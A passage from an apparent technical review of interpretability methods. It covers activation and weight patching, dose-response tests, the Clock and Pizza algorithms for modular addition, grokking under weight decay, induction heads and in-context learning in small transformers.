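OpenMath2's late layers worked just as well when the early layers came from the base model. In the instruction-tuned models, most of the late layers' effect depended on changes in the earlier layers, so patching only the late layers into the base model would have understated their role.

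Zhou also ran a controlled experiment in which two LoRA fine-tunes learned identical answers in four formats, but one learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to made-up codes. The codes raised C by 5.56 logits on Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B, and it rose for all three seeds on both models. Yet every fine-tune used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. A change in training can therefore alter a model's internals in the same direction in every run without visibly changing the measured behavior. The test covered only the first token of each answer, so it can't show how whole answers depend on the early layers.

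### Removal and restoration

Patching a component's activation from B into A tests whether the component is enough to produce the behavior, while removing the component from B tests whether B needs it. The best way to remove it is usually to replace its activation with A's on the same prompt, because setting it to zero can damage the model in unrelated ways. If B's rate of the behavior falls from 62% to 20%, the removal has eliminated 42 points of the 60-point gap between the models, or 70%. B should otherwise keep working normally. If it also stops answering simple questions, the drop is weak evidence about what causes the behavior.

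The two tests can disagree when several components are involved. Suppose that B contains components X and Y and A contains neither:

| What the behavior requires | Effect of adding only X to A | Effect of removing only X from B |
|---|---|---|
| Either X or Y | The behavior appears | Nothing changes |
| Both X and Y | Nothing changes | The behavior disappears |

A researcher who ran only one of the tests could wrongly dismiss X. Redundancy of the first kind is common enough that, according to Barez and colleagues, a small circuit is rarely both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. To detect this redundancy, the researcher can replace all the candidates in B with A's versions and then restore them one at a time or in pairs.

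*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a base version of Llama-3.2-3B and an instruction-tuned version on tasks such as answering entirely in capital letters. Removing a few important attention heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of the lost performance. The heads apparently passed on a signal that they couldn't create. A group of neurons in earlier layers did much better on both the removal and restoration tests.

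Sun and colleagues found these neurons by weight patching, which means copying a component's weights, rather than its activations, from one model to the other. Activations also reflect changes in earlier components, so copying weights isolates what training changed in the component itself. This makes weight patching useful for finding where a setting had its effect, provided that the two models' weights still correspond, as they usually do in forked runs. Sun and colleagues' score has the same form as R but measures similarity to an internal "instruction" direction, so they checked the main results against behavior.

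Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient-based estimate took 6 and 28 seconds, respectively. The estimate found 80% of the exact method's top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one, so it works better as a first screen than as a final test.

### Dose response

A sweep contains many models besides the chosen pair. If a component produces the behavior, its strength should vary with the setting in a way that can explain the behavior at every value. In this invented sweep, Z₁ and Z₂ are the strengths of two candidate features:

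| Weight decay | Harmful answers | Z₁ | Z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.12 | 62% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.16 | 65% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Both features are stronger at 0.12 than at 0.10, but only Z₁ jumps along with the behavior. Z₂ rises steadily, as a side effect of weight decay might. Still, Z₂ could be the cause if the behavior starts once Z₂ passes about 0.55. A partial patch can test this. Instead of replacing A's activation h_A with B's activation h_B, the researcher inserts

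h_A + α(h_B − h_A)

and raises α from 0 to 1. If Z₂ has a trigger point at 0.55, patching it into the model trained at 0.10 should have little effect until α reaches about one half, and then a large one. If nothing happens even at α = 1, Z₂ is probably a side effect, or it works only together with something else.

The relationship should also hold among sibling runs at the same setting, since average Z₁ could rise and fall with the success rate across settings even if the runs with high Z₁ weren't the ones that succeeded. A dose response alone is only a correlation. The evidence that a feature causes the behavior is much stronger if patching the amount of the feature found at a new setting into A reproduces the behavior rate at that setting.

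### Interventions during training

Patching a finished model can show what produces the behavior now, but not what led training to it. A component might help a mechanism form and then become unnecessary, so removing it at the end would have no effect. Barez and colleagues describe a related case involving induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Some later turn into heads of another kind, which become more important for learning from examples in a prompt. Testing only the final model would miss their earlier role.

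To test whether training needs the component to produce the behavior, a researcher can fork a run shortly before the component forms. The researcher adds a penalty that blocks the component in a run at the setting's usual value for producing the behavior, and a reward that promotes it in a run at the other value. If the component is an important step, the first run should lose the behavior and the second should gain it. Each run needs a control that applies an equally strong penalty or reward to an unrelated component, because any extra training term may slow learning or push the network toward a different solution.

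Blocking a component may only delay the behavior, as happened when researchers suppressed syntactic attention in a masked language model. A delay suggests that the component helps the behavior develop but that the network can also learn it another way. In a short experiment, a delay could look like a permanent loss, so the blocked runs should continue well past the point at which unblocked runs usually learn the behavior.

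Barez and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Olsson and colleagues as an example of promotion. Induction heads depend on an earlier head that copies information from each token to the next position. Olsson and colleagues built this step into the attention calculation. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text to improve their predictions, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. The experiment gives stronger evidence about how the ability develops than removing induction heads after training does, although changing the architecture may have other effects.

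### Repetition on fresh pairs

Reporting the best of many components exaggerates that component's effect, just as reporting the best of several pairs does. Suppose 1,000 components have no effect, and measurement noise gives their R values a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest R will still average about 0.16. To avoid this, the researcher can again use new seeds, choosing the component, the measure of behavior and the prompts on one set of pairs, then calculating R on a second set trained with different seeds.

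For forked runs, the new pairs should start from several checkpoints, preferably from separate pretraining runs, because even ten pairs forked from one checkpoint may all share its peculiarities. If the models were trained independently, the researcher also has to match their coordinates before patching and identify the component by its function rather than its position.

The report should include every pair, even those where the behavior did not differ. An average R of 0.5 could mean that the component accounts for half of the difference in behavior in every pair, or for all of it in half of the pairs. In the second case, networks may produce the same behavior in at least two ways.

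### How patches can mislead

A patch can put a model in a state that it never enters on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common and gave a simple geometric reason. Suppose all of a model's natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, including the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Patching the second coordinate of (0, 0.9) into (0.9, 0) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the center and therefore outside the circle. Later layers may respond to that point in ways unrelated to the model's normal behavior.

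*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a check for this. It measures how far a patched activation a is from the component's usual activations, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)].

By default, the library flags values of D above 2, and treats a flagged patch as suspicious if it has at least a tenth of the original effect. That cutoff is too low for activations with many coordinates. With 512 coordinates and a normal distribution, D is typically about 23. It's better to set the cutoff from the unpatched model's activations.

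In a minimal pair, the changed setting can create a feature in B that A never forms. B's activation will then be unusual for A even if the feature really is the cause, so a flag is a reason to examine the result more closely, not to discard it. One check is whether activations in the patched model's later layers come to resemble those in B. If they enter a state found in neither model, the patch has probably produced the behavior through an artificial mechanism.

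Patching along a single direction can also activate an unused pathway. Suppose the models differ in one coordinate that no later layer reads, and have the same value in a second coordinate that later layers do read. On some prompt, A is at (0, 0) and B is at (1, 0). If the researcher patches A with B's value along the diagonal, A moves to (½, ½). This changes the second coordinate and may change the behavior, even though that coordinate doesn't explain the difference between A and B. Patching each coordinate separately would reveal the problem, because neither patch would have any effect. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that such illusions can occur, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common they are in practice.

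The same paper cites evidence that interactions between components distort patching estimates more when the original and patched activations are far apart. This is another reason to prefer forked pairs close to the threshold.

#### Several explanations for one behavior

Even a patch that works as intended may fit more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of a network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had just two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could check every group of neurons. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both matched perfectly, each in several places.

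Suppose patching either X or Y from B into A gives an R of 0.70, and patching both gives 0.72. X and Y may be two steps in one chain, or two routes to the same result. To tell which, the researcher can patch X while holding Y at A's original value. If the effect disappears, X acts through Y, but if it remains, X has another route to the behavior.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on what it's for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that one could require only that an explanation predicts behavior or lets people change it. That may be enough for removing a harmful behavior from one model. It's less satisfactory for predicting how other models will behave, because two explanations that agree about the tested pair may make different predictions about a new model.

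### How far a result carries

Saying that two models have the "same" mechanism can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five kinds of correspondence:

| Correspondence | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | Components that form at a similar point in training |
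| Positional | Components in the same layer or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | Components that interact with others in the same way |
| Configurational | Components with a similar arrangement in weight or activation space |

Trott considers functional correspondence the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. The other kinds of correspondence can strengthen the case and show how the mechanisms differ.

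To try out the framework, Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads consistently appeared after around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. They developed almost identically across seeds of the same size, with an average correlation of 0.99. Their positions varied much more. Even among the smallest models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the models' predictions, so the experiment doesn't establish that they had the same function.

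In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what attention heads do, following Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the models had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads also changed roles, yet the model's performance stayed roughly stable.

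Tigges and colleagues disrupted particular connections between heads to measure how much the model relied on each step of the algorithm. The steps remained important after the circuit first formed, even as individual heads started and stopped contributing. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters used a broadly similar algorithm, with small differences in the types of heads involved. The researchers suggest that self-repair, in which some components compensate when others are lost, may help explain this stability, but they didn't test it.

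If an attention head does some job in model B but the same head in model A does not, that difference may not explain the behavior, because another head in A may do the job. Before attributing the behavior to the head in B, a researcher should search all of A for a component with the same function. A result about function, such as "models at the higher weight decay copy the name from earlier text", is also more likely to hold for a new pair than a result about head 6 in layer 4.

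The evidence that algorithms persist comes from simple tasks and one family of models. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, will show different patterns. For those tasks, a mechanism found in a small pair is best treated as a hypothesis about larger models and tested with a new pair at the larger size.

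## Two algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 mod 12. A small network can learn such sums perfectly and is simple enough for researchers to work out how it computes them.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer that added numbers mod 113 and found that it worked by adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on a + b mod 59 to see whether they always learn this method. They found that changing one setting could lead to a different method, with no loss of accuracy.

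### Adding angles and averaging points

Both methods start by placing the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle. The network learns a vector for each number, called its embedding, which is roughly

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. Networks usually learn several circles with different frequencies.

The method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, adds the angles of a and b. The network has only their sines and cosines, so it uses the identities

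cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

To score a possible answer c, it takes the dot product of this new point with (cos wc, sin wc). The resulting logit is

Q_Clock = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the right answer.

Every term in the identities multiplies a value from a by a value from b. Most of a transformer's layers only multiply their inputs by fixed weights, so they can't directly multiply one input by another. Attention can, because it calculates each token's attention weight from the input, then multiplies the token's values by that weight.

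The other method, the Pizza, averages the two embeddings:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center. Each answer therefore owns two opposite slices of the disc. The line's angle is only half of w(a + b), and the first factor can be negative, which puts the point on the opposite side. Absolute values solve both problems, because they remove the sign and because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Combining a few of them gives

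Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

An ordinary layer can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The Pizza therefore doesn't need attention to multiply anything.

The extra factor is a weakness when a and b lie almost opposite each other, because their average is near the center and all the logits are close to zero. With k = 1, two numbers 29 places apart have a factor of only 0.027. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

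### Turning attention up and down

To move between the two methods, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate, α. They replaced each attention matrix M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the network is an ordinary transformer. At α = 0 its attention is the same for every input and can't multiply one number's values by the other's.

They then used two diagnostics to classify networks automatically. One, gradient symmetry, is the average cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b, which describe how a logit responds to small changes in each embedding. It should be close to 1 for a Pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, and lower for a Clock, where the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

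Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the right answer depends on a − b. Let L(a, b) be that logit. Then

q = [average over d of std(L among pairs with a − b = d)] / std(L over all pairs).

If L depends only on a − b, as in a Pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same logit and q is 0. Zhong and colleagues report typical values of 0 to 0.4 for Pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for Clocks. Their two example networks differed clearly:

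| Measure | Constant attention (α = 0) | Learned attention (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They also isolated one circle at a time by deleting everything else from the embeddings. In the constant-attention network, accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm's weak spot. In the other network, accuracy didn't depend on a − b. This is stronger evidence than the diagnostics alone because it comes from an intervention.

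With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The Clock formula would explain about 80% even for a perfect Pizza, because the two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Both figures therefore fit a Pizza well, and the 75% doesn't mean that the network was mostly a Clock.

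Zhong and colleagues next trained many one-layer networks with α drawn at random between 0 and 1. At a width of 128, the networks switched clearly from Pizza to Clock as α rose. When the width also varied, from 32 to 512, the α at which they switched rose almost linearly with width. They attribute this to widening strengthening the linear layers more than the attention, because each attention weight is still a single number. To follow the trend further, they trained networks with a width of 1,024 and full attention. After several tries they got a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetry of 0.995, so full attention doesn't guarantee a Clock.

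Every network in these plots had 100% accuracy on held-out sums, so accuracy alone would not have shown any change at the threshold. Two such networks form a minimal pair only under a finer measure of behavior, such as distance irrelevance, which requires the logits but no access to the internals.

Unlike settings such as weight decay, the attention rate remains part of the finished network. At α = 0, attention can't do the multiplication that the Clock requires, so comparing the two extremes partly shows what each network can do. Networks on either side of the threshold give better evidence about which method training favors when both are available.

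### Runs that fit neither description

The main plots include only the 34.31% of one-layer networks that had circular embeddings, so the sharp boundary describes only those runs. Including the rest made the plots noisier. In the others, the embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these networks to later work. Excluding non-circular networks may also remove more runs at some attention rates than at others, since these networks appeared at low values of α. Among networks with two to four layers, only 6% to 12% were circular.

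Networks close to the boundary can fall between the two methods. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some of a network's circles may work as Clocks while others work as Pizzas. Patching a whole layer between two such networks would mix the two methods, so patching one circle at a time would be better.

The stage of training also affects which algorithm a network appears to use. In a network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded. A researcher who stopped this run early could have misclassified the network as using the Pizza algorithm.

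### How the Pizza doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues had checked that the layer after attention doubles the angle, but mainly by running it on every possible input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the layer's neurons double the angle.

Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, which determines the angle at which it responds most strongly. The neuron's output raises the logit of answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The phase in the output is almost exactly twice the phase in the input, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates the integral

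∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken from −π to π. Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The same account held in another 150 transformers, and Yip and colleagues used it to put a limit on the layer's error without running every input. It is hard to see how they could have done this if the account were badly wrong.

They also explain why the full logits of some supposed Pizza networks were closer to the Clock formula than to the Pizza formula. Neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which compensates when a and b are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had noticed matching extra circles in the embeddings, though removing them from a trained network lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. Isolating one circle removes this correction, which is probably why their Pizza formula fit the isolated circle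 so well.

### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza aren't separate algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the less radical argument in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you reconstruct a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

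A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this, but a network can do something similar with circles. Each neuron is active for a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Each circle narrows the answer to such a group, and only the right answer fits well on all the circles. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, for a modulus of 59, four circles with random frequencies are enough at least half the time, if the right answer has to score at least 0.4 more than every other answer, out of a maximum of 4.

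McCracken and colleagues found this pattern across many settings, depths and seeds. Networks trained on addition mod 66, which is not prime, also favored frequencies that divide 66 exactly. But they allow that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could carry out the same abstract procedure, much as two programs can implement the same search with different data structures. Their result is therefore compatible with a setting that changes how a network implements the procedure.

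Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't occur naturally. They downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and looked at the values entering the neurons for one frequency. If attention had already added the angles, these values should form a ring. In both networks, the values formed a filled disc, as expected for the Pizza, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance.

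They also trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of inputs (a, b) activated each neuron most. With both constant and learned attention, a and b were usually close together. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two attention types differed by only 0.034, while each differed by 0.17 to 0.20 from networks that join the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them.

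The disc in the original Clock is serious evidence against the claim that attention does all the multiplication. The case for treating the two kinds of network as the same is weaker. The difference between the attention types was small but statistically significant. By the same distance measure, their gradient symmetry differed by 0.775, compared with a maximum of about 1.35 between any two network types. The two diagnostics overlapped and sometimes failed to classify a network, but gradient symmetry clearly depended on the type of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in the learned-attention networks carried a term in a + b, of the kind that multiplication produces. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity, which still allows it some effect.

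Their comparison isn't a minimal pair either. The networks with learned attention had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of those with constant attention. Either setting might have hidden or enlarged a difference between the attention types.

The evidence supports the claim that α changes how a network computes its answer, but not the claim that the boundary separates two unrelated algorithms. A more cautious reading is that all these networks combine several circles, and that α changes how much of the computation attention does by multiplying. That share could be measured by fixing a trained network's attention at its average over all inputs. A network that relies on multiplication should then make many more mistakes, while a Pizza network should be almost unaffected.

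### Grokking

In the experiments on attention, accuracy stayed the same while the algorithm changed. Accuracy does change during grokking, another transition in modular addition, which depends on both weight decay and the number of training examples.

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of all pairs of numbers mod 113. The network memorized these pairs early but reached nearly 100% accuracy on new pairs only after about 10,000 epochs.

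Since they had already worked out the final method, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined restricted loss as the loss when only the five frequencies used by the finished network remain in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on them. These measures divide the run into three periods:

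| Epochs | Changes inside the network | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training examples without using the five frequencies | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall as the circuit forms | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorized solution and the weights shrink sharply | Falls suddenly |

The circuit thus grew gradually for thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. If a researcher compares two runs at epoch 9,000 and only one has generalized, both may contain the circuit, and the important difference may be how much memorization remains. Checking this with restricted loss takes some care, because the measure uses the frequencies of the finished network. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures at the end of training and apply them to earlier checkpoints.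 The researcher would have to keep training the slower run until it generalized, if it ever did, to learn which frequencies to look for.

#### Why the number of examples matters

With less weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to grok, and without any regularization they didn't grok at all. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* attributes both effects to competition under weight decay between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. The more efficient circuit produces the same logits with smaller weights.

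Memorizing another example takes larger weights, but a general method already handles it. Let P_mem(D) be the size of the weights needed to memorize D examples, and P_gen the size needed to generalize. The critical dataset size is the value of D at which

P_mem(D) = P_gen.

Above the critical dataset size, weight decay favors the generalizing circuit over the memorizing one. Its strength scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which penalty is smaller. The theory therefore predicts that changing weight decay alters how fast a network groks but not the critical dataset size.

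To measure separately how large the weights must be for memorizing and for generalizing, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorize, and others on so much data that the general method dominated. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the generalizing networks didn't.

They also predicted ungrokking, in which a network that has already generalized loses its accuracy when training continues on too few examples. Accuracy collapsed at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. This is good evidence for the theory, since few other explanations would have predicted it.

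The threshold was less sharp for networks trained from scratch. The researchers ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of the 200 runs ended with middling accuracy, and many others plateaued for millions of epochs before generalizing. The theory is also incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay.

#### A threshold or a deadline?

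Weight decay has a threshold of its own for grokking, even if it doesn't affect the critical dataset size. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) found this threshold in small four-layer transformers trained on half of all pairs mod 97. A logistic fit to 210 runs, with 10 to 30 seeds at each of 13 weight decay values, put it at 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). Almost no runs grokked below the threshold. Nearly all did at values from about 0.1 to 2, and the time they took fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 over that range.

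Some of the networks that failed may just have needed more training. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), the time a small network took to grok was inversely proportional to the learning rate times weight decay, which sets how much the weights shrink at each step. That result comes from a single seed, but it can be roughly checked against Verma's. If Verma's networks took 1,090 epochs at a weight decay of 0.1, they should take 10,000 at about 0.011. When Verma trained networks of the same size for 10,000 epochs on four kinds of modular arithmetic, the threshold was 0.0077 (0.0056 to 0.0106). The two figures are close, which suggests that the threshold depends largely on the length of training.

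Longer training can also reverse a network's success on new pairs. Of 20 networks that Verma trained for 20,000 epochs at weight decays from 0.1 to 2, four failed to keep their accuracy on these pairs. At a weight decay of 10, all the attention heads developed identical patterns and the network collapsed.

Attention heads also show that an internal difference can accompany a behavior without being needed for it. The heads in Verma's networks became less alike after grokking. Resetting two of the eight heads during training reduced this later variety, but all 20 networks still generalized, so the variety probably isn't what produces generalization.

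The threshold also depends on the architecture. For addition mod 97, it was 0.0511 in a plain network without attention and 0.0144 in Mamba, a design that processes its input in sequence.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) varies learning rate and weight decay together across 7,560 runs on addition mod 23. Some runs grokked, some only memorized the training examples, some learned them and then forgot them, and some never learned them. In the paper's example of grokking, the run reached 90% accuracy on new pairs after 8,300 updates. In its example of memorization, the learning rate times weight decay was about a tenth as large. If the number of updates needed to grok is inversely proportional to that product, the second run would need roughly 81,000.

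Another possibility is that too little weight decay prevents the circuit from forming at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes a threshold of weight decay below which two-layer networks don't develop the circular structure. Continuing some of the failed runs for ten times as long would help distinguish the two explanations. If the threshold falls to about a tenth of its former value, it mostly reflected how long the networks were trained. If it barely moves, weight decay probably determines which solution the network can reach.

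## Sudden learning in small language models

Small language models also learn some abilities suddenly, much as networks grok modular addition. In several experiments from 2022 and 2023, researchers found a change to the data, architecture or training loss that determines whether or when a mechanism or method appears. Newer work has changed how to interpret most of these results.

### Induction heads and smeared keys

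In-context learning means using earlier text in a prompt to do better on later text, without any change to the model's weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap grew from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4 in models with at least two layers, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. One-layer models never developed much in-context learning.

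Induction heads formed in the same period. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "Dursley" then also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the new "Mrs", the induction head looks for positions that record a preceding "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and raises its probability as the next token.

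The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads produce the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models might be learning to combine layers in general, which would make many mechanisms possible besides induction heads. Comparing one-layer and two-layer models doesn't settle this, because adding a second layer changes many other things too.

They therefore built the first step of the circuit into attention, the change that, as described earlier, let one-layer models learn in context and deeper models do so sooner. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier position. In the "smeared key" version, head h replaces each key k_j with

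σ(α_h) k_j + (1 − σ(α_h)) k_{j−1},

where α_h is one trainable number per head and σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1. The key can now include the previous token. The controls were the same models with ordinary keys.

A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so learning to combine layers can't explain its improvement. In deeper models, other mechanisms could still contribute. Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads, but they didn't run such tests on their largest models.

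Smeared keys would also help any other head that depends on which token came before. A useful control would mix in the key from two positions back instead. This adds the same number of parameters, but a head that relied on it would copy the token after the right one. If in-context learning improved as much as it does with smeared keys, induction would be a doubtful explanation.

In deeper models, the smeared key changes only the timing of in-context learning, which context length can also affect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal in-context task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and found that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the context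 length, so doubling a long context should make it take about four times as long. Runs with longer contexts therefore need more training before they can be judged failures.

### Using the prompt or memorizing the answers

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which kinds of training data lead to in-context learning. They trained small transformers on sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorize the labels in its weights. In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times, so the model could instead copy its label from earlier in the sequence. Another character also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label wouldn't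 work.

Two tests separated these strategies. One used new characters with labels assigned at random in each sequence, so only the context could help. The other used familiar characters that hadn't appeared earlier in the sequence, so only memorized labels could help.

Making more of the training sequences bursty increased in-context learning and reduced memorization. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effects, and in-context learning required both burstiness and many characters. The model trained on 1,600 characters memorized labels much more slowly even at equal numbers of exposures per character, so seeing each character less often does not by itself explain the weaker memorization.

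When a sequence isn't bursty, its context usually doesn't contain the answer, so a model trained on many such sequences has to memorize. This side effect of varying burstiness is harder to remove, and it means the comparison doesn't show whether a model would learn to memorize or to use the context if both strategies always worked.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) made every sequence bursty and trained most models for 50 million steps, 100 times as long as in the earlier work. In-context learning appeared and then faded, while memorization slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. This happened with both seeds they tried.

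Comparing two models can therefore give different results at different training steps. For example, using more drawings of each character raised the peak of in-context learning but also made it fade faster. Early in training, a model trained on 20 drawings per character could look better than one trained on 10, but later it could look worse.

Singh and colleagues then varied L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights closely related to weight decay. At moderate strengths, in-context learning no longer faded within the training time they tested, but the models memorized little or nothing. At higher strengths, in-context learning faded again, and memorization never developed. A search that assumed a single threshold could miss this middle range. Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorization does, an idea that resembles one explanation of grokking.

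They also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. Applying it only to the image encoder or only to the feed-forward layers (which process each position separately) reduced the fading, but applying it only to the attention layers didn't stop it. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward layers store memorized information, so these results fit the idea that the two strategies compete.

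Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer, perhaps because the extra capacity reduced competition between the two strategies. To test whether width simply makes a network better at using the context, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve. Extra width consistently helped memorization but not in-context learning, so reduced competition is the better explanation. All this evidence is indirect, because they inferred the competition from behavior and didn't identify either circuit.

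*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) revises this account. It proposes that the strategies cooperate as well as compete, and gives a small mathematical model of how one can emerge and later give way to the other. It also reports that in-context learning lasts if the data is changed so that the final example matches one in the context. This result fits Singh and colleagues' guess that in-context learning loses out because attention can't match the examples perfectly. Matching the examples changes less than burstiness does, because the context can contain the answer in both versions, but it does make the task easier.

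Real language models both memorize facts and learn from their prompts, and skewed data may help explain how. When Chan and colleagues made a few characters common and most rare, as with words in natural languages, a single model could memorize the common characters and still learn new ones from context. In the longer runs by Singh and colleagues, moderate skew delayed the loss of in-context learning but didn't prevent it.

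### The number of training tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler problem whose best possible answers can be calculated. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The prompt contains up to 16 examples with y = w·x plus noise, and the transformer has to predict y for each new x. During training, w comes from a fixed set of M vectors. The training runs differ in M, and the test of in-context learning uses vectors outside this set.

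One ideal method, called dMMSE, assumes that w is one of the training vectors and averages them according to how well they fit the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢw⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The other, ridge regression, allows w to be any vector from a normal distribution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example inputs.

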